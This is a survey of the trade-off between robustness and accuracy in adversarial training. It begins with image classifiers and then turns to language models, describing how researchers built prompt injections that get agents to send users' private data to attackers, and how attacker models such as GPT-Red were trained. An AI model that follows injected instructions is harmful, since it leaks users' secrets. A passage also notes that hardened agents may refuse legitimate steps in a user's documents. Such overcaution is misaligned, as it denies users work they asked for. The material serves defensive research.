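Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also has many weak features, each equal to a small multiple of the label, $\eta y$, plus random noise with variance 1.

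If η = 0.03, one weak feature is nearly useless on its own, because its sign matches the label only about 51% of the time. Averaging 10,000 weak features reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01, while the mean stays at 0.03 times the label. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average is correct about 99.9% of the time, which is better than the strong feature.

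An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature by that amount against the label, which moves its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The classifier that averages the weak features is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
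| Sign of the averaged weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

A more complicated classifier might combine the two kinds of feature, but a theorem limits how much this can achieve. Let $p$ be the probability that the strong feature is correct. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, then against an attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta$ or more,

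$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The factor in front of δ is 19 when $p = 0.95$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature reaches.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features average about −0.03. In clean data, these are the 5% of negative examples with a misleading strong feature, so the correct answer is −1. Under attack, they are mostly the 95% of positive examples with a correct strong feature, whose weak features the attacker has shifted, so the correct answer is +1. The classifier cannot tell the two groups apart. If it switches its answer from −1 to +1 on some of these inputs, it gets a fraction of the 5% wrong on clean data and the same fraction of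 the 95% right under attack, so the gain is 19 times the loss.

The theorem describes the distribution itself, so it holds even with unlimited training data. It assumes an imperfect strong feature, overlapping classes, and an attacker who can shift every feature by at least 2η. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a standard type of linear classifier and slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 0.04 in this example), ordinary training produces more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training produces 95% for both, so the gain in robust accuracy is clearly worth the loss of about five points in clean accuracy.

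The construction proves that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but photographs may not resemble it. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored them. This suggests that the mechanism operates in at least one real dataset, though a simple one.

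People recognise objects accurately and are not fooled by faint changes to pixels, which is an objection to the claim that robustness reduces accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use cues that people ignore. On this view, a robust model has to give up those cues and loses some accuracy as a result.

### Whether real classes are far enough apart

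Yang and colleagues argue that the conflict does not arise for real pictures. They call a set of classes r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. A classifier could then assign each picture to the class with the nearest possible member. An unaltered picture is at distance zero from its own class. If an attacker moves it by less than $r$, it is still closer to its own class than to any other, so the classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to such changes.

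Yang and colleagues measured the distances between pictures from different classes in four datasets, taking the largest difference at any single pixel. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures from different classes differed by 0.212, or about 54 brightness levels, while the usual perturbation budget is eight levels. After they excluded a few duplicates and very noisy pictures, the smallest distance in every dataset was at least three times the usual budget. The classes in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues are not separated in this way, because the noise can take any value and either class can produce any combination of weak features. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification.

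The argument is weakest where it moves from the pictures in a dataset to all possible pictures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about complete classes, but that they measured only samples. The difference matters a great deal when pictures have thousands of pixels. In the example above, two inputs from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 2, over 30 times the attacker's budget, in at least one of the 10,000 noisy features. A dataset of such inputs would easily pass the separation test, even though no accurate classifier for it can be robust. Unrelated photographs are also bound to differ a lot at some pixel, whether or not they show the same kind of object.

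Even if the classes are separated, training still has to find the classifier. Computing the one in the proof requires the distance to every possible picture of a cat, not just to the cats in the training data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learning algorithm can always find a perfectly accurate one. These two facts do not imply that an algorithm can learn a classifier with both properties.

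The experiments by Yang and colleagues support the idea that the difficulty lies in learning. Under attack, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of its training pictures but only 43.51% of the test pictures. It failed to generalise, much like the networks with robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues studied.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, this raised one robust network's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Its clean accuracy was 4.0 points below an ordinary network's when neither used dropout, and 2.6 points below when both did. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network with dropout reached 84.69% clean accuracy, still nine points below ordinary training.

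### A shortage of data as the cause

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation for the loss of accuracy that holds even if a perfect classifier exists. They show that training on extra examples can increase error on ordinary inputs even when every extra example has the correct label. Their proof is for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results.

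Suppose the true weights for three inputs are (1, 0, 2), and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1), whose correct output is 2. Many sets of weights fit this example. The method in the analysis chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is (0, 0, 2). The first weight is wrong and the other two are right.

We now add a second example, the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1. The first two weights must add up to 1, and the smallest solution splits the total equally, so the new weights are (0.5, 0.5, 2). The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was correct, is now wrong by 0.5.

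If the second input varies much more than the first in ordinary data, this makes the predictions worse. Say both inputs vary independently around zero, with a variance of 1 for the first and 10 for the second. The average squared error was 1 before the extra example, and afterwards it is

$$0.5^2 \times 1 + 0.5^2 \times 10 = 2.75.$$

A third example that removed the remaining freedom in the weights would bring the error to zero. More generally, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that extra data do not increase the error if the examples together determine every weight, or if all the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

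In this account the loss of accuracy disappears with enough data, while in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues it remains with any amount of data. The available measurements do not settle the matter. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they added labelled pictures. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they trained with few pictures, especially on handwritten digits, but reduced it when they used more. The experiments used different attacks and datasets, and the gap may first open and then close as data is added. The two theories differ about unlimited data, and neither set of measurements extends that far.

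If the problem is a shortage of data, unlabelled pictures may help, because they are much easier to collect than labelled ones. In robust self-training, an ordinarily trained model first labels a large number of new pictures. A second model then learns from both the original and the new pictures, with adversarial changes. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the corresponding method for their linear problem removes the trade-off entirely. On CIFAR-10 with extra unlabelled pictures, robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every dataset size, with the largest gains for small datasets. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that robust self-training also mostly eliminated the trade-off in a simple curve-fitting problem.

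Robust self-training appears to need the extra pictures. Yang and colleagues tested a version that used only the labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, and its clean accuracy was between 83.87% and 85.11%, compared with 83.51% for plain adversarial training and 93.81% for ordinary training.

### How TRADES sets the balance

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives the developer a setting for the balance between the two accuracies. Under attack, a model fails on the pictures it already gets wrong and also on those it gets right but that an allowed change can turn into errors. TRADES has a separate term for each problem:

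$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\Vert\, f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big) \Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are the same. The second term does not use the correct label and penalises any change in the model's answer. The weight β sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy. The standard objective from Mądry and colleagues has no such weight, because it uses only the altered pictures.

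Two models classifying the same photograph of a stop sign can illustrate the effect of β. The only possible answers are "stop sign" and "other". Model A gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.95 for the clean picture and 0.45 under attack. Model B gives it 0.80 for the clean picture and 0.70 under attack.

| Model | Ordinary loss | KL term | Total at β = 0.1 | Total at β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
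| A | 0.051 | 0.590 | 0.110 | 0.641 |
| B | 0.223 | 0.026 | 0.226 | 0.249 |

Training selects the more confident model A when β is below about 0.3 and the steadier model B when β is higher. B correctly classifies the attacked picture that A gets wrong, but it has lower confidence on the clean picture. On harder photographs, this lower confidence can lead to mistakes.

Yang and colleagues trained networks with three values of β. The table shows the networks' clean accuracy and their accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet classes. The attack on Restricted ImageNet used a much smaller perturbation budget of 0.005.

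| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Restricted ImageNet, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 93.47% | 7.89% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 92.27% | 79.90% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 90.75% | 82.28% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 88.92% | 82.13% |

On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 1 to 3 lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raises robust accuracy by 2.4 points. Raising β to 6 lowers clean accuracy by another 1.8 points without improving robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, both accuracies rise as β goes from 1 to 3, and the trade-off between them begins only above 3.

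The effect of β also depends on the size of the network. On handwritten digits, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered a small network's clean accuracy from 99.26% to 97.54% and its robust accuracy from 96.60% to 93.68%, while a larger network lost no accuracy on either measure. A higher β does not reliably increase robustness, so a developer has to try several values.

### The gap across 186 published models

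*VanillaBench* (July 2026) compares 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models, which RobustBench itself does not do. For each robust model, it subtracts the accuracy of an ordinary reference model from the robust model's clean accuracy.

*VanillaBench* uses five references because no single one is the obvious choice. Three come from public leaderboards for ordinary image classification: the best model, the median model and the median of the top ten. The fourth is the best model available in the year the robust model appeared. The fifth is an ordinary model with the same architecture (the same arrangement and size of layers). The table gives the mean shortfall in percentage points.

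| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Below the best model | Below the median model | Below the matched architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

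CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small pictures as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes. The loss of accuracy is more than twice as large on CIFAR-100 by either measure, so a result on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to how much accuracy a service with many kinds of sign would lose.

On ImageNet, the measured loss in accuracy doubles when robust models are compared with the best ordinary model, which scores 91.0%, instead of the median one, which scores 82.6%. Many robust models use older or smaller designs that would fall well short of 91.0% even with ordinary training, so the gap to the best model combines the effect of adversarial training with the effect of a weaker design. That gap is still the relevant figure for a company that is free to deploy any model. The matched figure is closer to the loss caused by adversarial training itself, and it is the one that bears on the theories above.

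The matched figures depend on one person's judgement, because Niklas Bunzel, the sole author, chose the matches by hand. Of the 184 models with a match, 94 have only a proxy, a related architecture with a published accuracy. For instance, WideResNet-40-8 stands in for the much larger WideResNet-70-16. With exact matches only, the mean gap is 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget and 14.0 for CIFAR-100, though the CIFAR-100 figure comes from just ten models. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, so the figure of 8.5 points is the most reliable of the four.

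An exact match covers only the architecture. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used additional training data, so the comparison may set a robust model with extra pictures against an ordinary one without them. For many ImageNet models, Bunzel also took the accuracy from an original training recipe when a better one was available. Both choices would make the cost look smaller than it is. (Some of the figure captions in *VanillaBench* also conflict with its tables. One claims that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, although the mean in the tables is 87.49%.)

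The means include weak and outdated models, one of which is almost 55 points less accurate than the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model. Among the ten most robust models for each dataset, the accuracy gap to the best ordinary model is 5.9 points for CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget, 21.2 for CIFAR-100 and 13.1 for ImageNet. The accuracy loss has therefore fallen substantially on CIFAR-10. Only two robust models exceed their matched reference, both by less than half a point. The newest of the 186 models dates from 2024.

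### Whether more data and computation remove the cost

The most thorough test of scale is also from 2024. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. In its simplest form, for artificial pictures of perfect quality, the formula is

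$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains however large they become. The loss here is the TRADES loss with β = 5, so it includes both clean and adversarial performance.

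According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for its amount of training data. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation, scored about one point higher. With more computation, the largest network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points above the earlier robustness record, and 93.68% clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* lists a later model with 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% clean accuracy.

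The robust network's clean accuracy of 93.68% is only about two percentage points below the 95% to 96% that *VanillaBench* reports for ordinary networks of this family. Scale had therefore removed much of the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The comparison favours the robust network, though, because it trained on about 300 million synthetic images that the ordinary networks did not have.

Robustness was much further from the goal. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching the human level, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available at the time. An extrapolation this long is very uncertain, but it makes scaling alone an unpromising strategy for the methods they tested.

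To find out why the curve levels off, the researchers examined the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under attack. Three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the altered pictures. The team counted a picture as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the pictures were invalid because the attack had left no recognisable object of the labelled class. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

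If people could read all the pictures that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit. Removing the 727 invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study is small, and the participants misread some of these pictures even before the attack. Still, the three participants were insiders with no obvious reason to exaggerate their mistakes, and a change of eight brightness levels can plausibly alter what people see in a blurry picture of 32 by 32 pixels when an attacker computes the change on a robust network.

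These pictures also weaken the argument from separated classes, because the classes as people see them are closer together than the distances within the dataset suggest. Yang and colleagues found at least 54 brightness levels between CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes, but some changes of eight levels or fewer were enough to make people see a different object. Bartoldson and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that attacks during training produce invalid pictures. In those cases adversarial training penalises the network for giving the answer people would give, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the choice of budget.

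### Recent methods that claim a better balance

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trace part of the lost accuracy to how adversarial training treats borderline pictures, which the model classifies correctly but can be made to misclassify with a tenth of the usual attack budget. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, weakening the training attack on these pictures hardly changed robust accuracy, and at a suitable strength it improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other pictures greatly reduced robustness.

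Their method, RAAT, therefore attacks borderline pictures less strongly. It also blends two attacked versions of the same picture, and trains the model to answer the blend with its answers to the two unattacked versions, mixed in the same proportions. The table compares RAAT on CIFAR-10 with standard PGD training, TRADES and Cons-AT, an earlier method that also rewards consistent answers. Each figure is an average of three runs, and robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

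| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 86.90% | 50.83% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |

RAAT improves on PGD training in all four columns, so it raises both clean and robust accuracy. However, the gains are small. On the smaller network, it leads Cons-AT by about 0.3 points in clean accuracy and 0.2 points in robust accuracy, roughly as much as the results vary between runs. With the larger network on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, RAAT is 1.3 points more robust than TRADES but 1.8 points less accurate on clean images.

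A stronger variant, built on the existing method ReBAT, reached 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy on a third network, compared with 82.09% and 50.72% for ReBAT. None of these comparisons includes an ordinary model, but *VanillaBench* reports 93.02% for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so RAAT's clean accuracy there is still more than nine points lower.

Wang and colleagues' sparse fine-tuning method updates only about 5% of the weights. It starts from networks without adversarial training, so its results show the loss of accuracy directly. The figures below are for one vision transformer, a type of network that divides a picture into patches.

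| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean, all weights updated | Clean, sparse | Robust, all weights updated | Robust, sparse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.26% | 85.04% | 82.55% | 41.16% | 41.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.10% | 64.14% | 62.60% | 22.58% | 21.80% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 80.94% | 58.82% | 54.40% | 14.92% | 14.34% |

The sparse method leaves most of the weights unchanged, but it loses more clean accuracy than full adversarial training on all three datasets. It preserves clean accuracy better with the TRADES objective on CIFAR-10, where it reaches 87.00% clean and 41.04% robust accuracy, compared with 86.24% and 41.38% when all the weights change. Even in this best case, clean accuracy is more than nine points below the original network's, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not eliminate the trade-off.

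## Adversarial training of language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and many connect it to tools, such as functions that read and send email. A model that uses tools on someone's behalf is called an agent. Some users attempt a jailbreak, which means trying to get help that the developer has forbidden. Agents also face prompt injection, in which the user is harmless but an attacker has hidden instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.

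Adversarial training follows the same outline for language models as for image models. However, the image methods relied on a numerical limit on how much an input could change and on gradients with respect to pixels, and neither is easy to apply to text.

### What changes when the input is text

A small enough ε ensures that an altered picture still shows the same sign. Text has no comparable measure. Deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas adding three paragraphs to an email does not change a user's request to summarise it. Threat models for text therefore tend to state which part of the input the attacker controls and allow any wording there.

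Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, use a threat model of this kind for Google DeepMind's Gemini models. Write $x$ for the user's request, $d$ for private information in the conversation, $a$ for the attacker's text and $M$ for the model. The attacker looks for

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,d}\big[\,S\big(M(x, d, a),\, d\big)\big],$$

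where $S$ is 1 if the model's output sends the private information to the attacker and 0 otherwise. The formula averages over many requests and secrets because the attacker does not know what a particular victim has discussed with the model. It contains no limit on the size of $a$.

Words are also discrete. An attacker can raise a pixel's brightness by one level but can't change the word "invoice" by a similarly small amount, so following a gradient may lead to a point that matches no word. The attacker has to try real tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 gives $10^{100}$ possible strings of 20 tokens.

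Researchers do not agree on the strongest way to search for text that attacks a language model, whereas image researchers could use PGD and later AutoAttack as common tests. Shi and colleagues ran three search methods against the same version of Gemini in the same scenario. The best text from one method succeeded in 94.6% of the test conversations, while the best text from another succeeded in none, so a developer who used only the weaker method would have thought the problem solved.

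It can also be hard to tell whether an attack has worked. For a jailbreak, developers must decide whether a long answer would help a criminal, and they usually have another language model do this because there are thousands of answers to grade. The grading model's mistakes then affect both the training and the test. Prompt injection is easier to score, because a program can check whether the agent called a forbidden function with private data.

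That check returns only yes or no, which gives a search little guidance on which failed attacks to refine. Shi and colleagues had a model grade the near misses, but it had difficulty ranking them. In one common near miss, the agent wrote to the attacker's address but put "PLACEHOLDER" in place of the private data, and it was unclear whether such an attack was worth refining. For one search method, they instead used edit distance, roughly the number of characters that separate the model's output from the function call the attacker wants.

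### Fixed attacks, renewed attacks and changed activations

The simplest form of adversarial training uses a fixed collection of attacks. The developer attacks an existing model, pairs each successful attack $a_i$ with a safe response $r_i$, and trains on the pairs like any other data:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i, a_i),\, r_i\big).$$

A language model can be adversarially trained with one round of attacks followed by ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The training objective does not cover attacks found later against the new weights. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that defences trained on existing attacks failed against attackers who adapted to them, as did every other kind of defence tested.

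A developer can instead generate new attacks during training, so that each $a_i$ is an attack on the current weights. This is closer to the min-max objective for pictures, but finding an attack takes much more computation for text. Mądry and colleagues used seven gradient steps per picture. In the Gemini study, finding one effective text took between 540 and about 125,000 queries to the model. The text then worked in many conversations, which reduces the computation needed per conversation. A developer can reduce it further by training a separate model to write attacks.

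Latent adversarial training avoids the search through words. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces activations, which are numbers that the later layers use. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, change these numbers directly and leave the text alone. Let $h_\theta$ be the layers up to the point of the change and $g_\theta$ the layers after it. The basic objective is then

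$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\, r_i\big).$$

Activations vary continuously, so the search can follow gradients as PGD does. The extra computation is in calculating gradients for δ, and the developer does not need an example of every kind of attack. A budget ε again limits the size of δ, but nobody can say which texts it covers. Some changes to the activations may correspond to no possible text, and some texts may change the activations by more than ε.

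The search above accepts any change that makes the safe response less likely, so it may only make the model produce gibberish. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a targeted version, which looks for changes that cause a particular failure, such as agreeing to a harmful request. It applies them to the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Adding targeted latent training to existing training methods made models more robust to jailbreaks that the training had not included.

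A related method changes the numbers that represent each input token. Shi and colleagues summarise work by Xhonneux and colleagues (2024), who trained on such changes with a second loss that rewards good performance on ordinary tasks. Some of the resulting robustness carried over to attacks made of real words, which suggests that changing these numbers can substitute for a search through text and require less computation.

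### How Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5

In a study published in May 2025, Shi and colleagues tested an agent whose user asks for a summary of an email or calendar invitation that contains an attack. Earlier in the conversation, the user has revealed a passport number, a social security number or a password reset token. The attack succeeds if the agent calls a function that sends this information to the attacker.

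For each scenario they wrote 2,000 synthetic conversations with different secrets and divided them into sets for developing and testing attacks. The three search methods were:

- Actor-Critic, in which one model proposes attack texts and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that the target will comply.
- Beam Search, which adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise this probability.
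- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which refines several texts, drops the weak ones and needs to see only the target's output.

Gemini 2.0 without defences was easy to attack. In every scenario, at least one attack method found a text that succeeded in more than 70% of the test conversations, and the attack cost under $10.

To build the training data for Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind first generated conversations involving many tools and kinds of private information. It then used the three search methods to find successful attacks, and had a model rewrite these attacks for new situations, which produced many thousands more.

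Shi and colleagues also needed an example of the right response to each successful attack. To get these, they added a warning to the end of the prompt telling the model not to expose private information, and kept the responses in which the attack failed. Another model then removed any response that still followed the attacker's instructions. The remaining responses did what the user had asked, such as summarising the email. Because the model had written them itself, they were close to what it would normally write, which Shi and colleagues hoped would limit damage to its other abilities.

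The developers fine-tuned the model on these pairs and also applied reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses and so needs no written examples. The training set included the email function, but they held out the calendar function for testing. They also used different conversations and secrets in training and testing.

### Old and new attacks on Gemini 2.5

The first test used 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools that were absent from the adversarial training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had run only this test.

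They then reran the searches on Gemini 2.5 itself. The table shows the share of test conversations in which each method's best text obtained the passport number.

| Scenario and method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
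| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, by which they mean percentage points, since the mean falls from 89.4% to 42.1%. This average overstates the protection, because an attacker can choose the best method, which on Gemini 2.5 still succeeds 53.6% of the time in the email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar one. TAP found its best texts for Gemini 2.5 after 2,160 queries in each scenario, fewer than the 2,700 and 4,320 it needed for Gemini 2.0.

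The model did worst when both the tool and the attack were new to it, which is a likely situation for an agent in use. Attacks then succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 18% for old attacks using unfamiliar tools and 53.6% for new attacks using the familiar email tool. Neither the unfamiliar tool nor the new attacks can therefore fully explain the 94.6% on their own. The comparison is rough, because the old attacks covered more tools and more kinds of private data.

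Adversarial training worked best against Beam Search, whose random tokens look nothing like ordinary writing. TAP and Actor-Critic produce natural sentences, which are harder to tell from legitimate instructions. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability also made these attacks harder to stop, since a model that follows instructions better can be easier to attack. They report no results for Gemini 2.5 without adversarial training, so the training's true effect could be larger or smaller than the table suggests. They used the same search methods in training and testing, and concede that they cannot quantify the protection against other methods.

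A warning in the prompt made more difference than the training. In the calendar scenario, it reduced TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.0 from 100% to 10.8%. With the same warning, the rate on Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%. If both tests used 500 conversations, as the earlier ones did, TAP succeeded in 23 fewer conversations on the newer model. The warning also has a drawback, because a user may really want the agent to send a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning suits their test, in which the attacker needs only one function call, and may do worse against longer attacks.

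Attacks developed against a defended model are sometimes weaker than attacks developed against the undefended one. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences that work without retraining the model, including the warning, against all three search methods. The attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations. They did worse in the other eight, perhaps because the defence gave the search a poor signal without making the model safe. Athalye and colleagues had found the same problem in image classifiers with obfuscated gradients, so a careful test includes both kinds of attack.

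### Whether the model's general ability suffered

Shi and colleagues claim that adversarial training made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably reducing its performance on other tasks. Their evidence about performance is that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, which was similar to other top models at the time. LMArena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers.

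The score shows that a model can be adversarially trained and still be competitive. It is only weak evidence that the training did not reduce performance, because there is no score for the same model without it, or for a matched ordinary model like those in *VanillaBench*. Other improvements from one generation to the next could easily hide a small loss.

Shi and colleagues cite four studies in which adversarial fine-tuning often caused a small but noticeable drop in general performance. Three are from 2024, by groups led by Sheshadri, Yu and Liu, and the fourth is from 2025, by Lu and colleagues. Shi and colleagues offer Gemini as evidence that this doesn't always happen. Gemini may be a counterexample, since the adversarial data were only part of a larger training mixture and the safe responses resembled the model's usual output. But the four studies are the better guide for a developer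 who fine-tunes a finished model, at least until someone publishes a comparison with and without the adversarial data.

A chat leaderboard would also miss the most likely side effect of training a model to disregard instructions in documents. When a user asks an agent to carry out the steps in a colleague's email, the model may refuse or leave out a step. Only a test with harmless requests of this kind would show how often this happens.

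### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI has gone further in renewing its attacks. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker trained with reinforcement learning to look for weaknesses in its browser agent. In the same month, OpenAI admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

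In July 2026 OpenAI described a stronger attacker, GPT-Red. It sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again until it reaches a goal such as uploading sensitive data to an outside server (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs (post-training follows a model's initial training on general text). It then used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports a sixfold reduction in failures on its hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions.

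Training against GPT-Red can be expected to help only with attacks that GPT-Red can find. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), GPT-Red is weak at attacks that develop over several exchanges and has limited ability to find attacks that hide instructions in images.

OpenAI continued this training for its next flagship model, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two measurements of the result. In OpenAI's own tests, which use GPT-Red, the share of indirect injections that the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, making failures about 18 times rarer. Gray Swan, a security firm, tested the model with 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on, about a threefold reduction.

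The difference between 18 and three may partly come from the measures, since one counts single queries and the other counts sets of 15. A difference would also be expected if training protects best against the attacker used in it. OpenAI tried to test for this with jailbreaks by generating half of its fixed prompts with an attacker that had supplied no training data, and Astra refused at high rates. Astra also did better than earlier models against held-out attackers that could adapt over several exchanges.

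### Prompt injection figures for 2026 models

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for Anthropic's model. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some scenarios must be much harder for the attacker than others. Rates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%.

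By July 2026 the figures were much lower. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results for that model and others on a newer benchmark, which Gray Swan built with model developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards. It consists of 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

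| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
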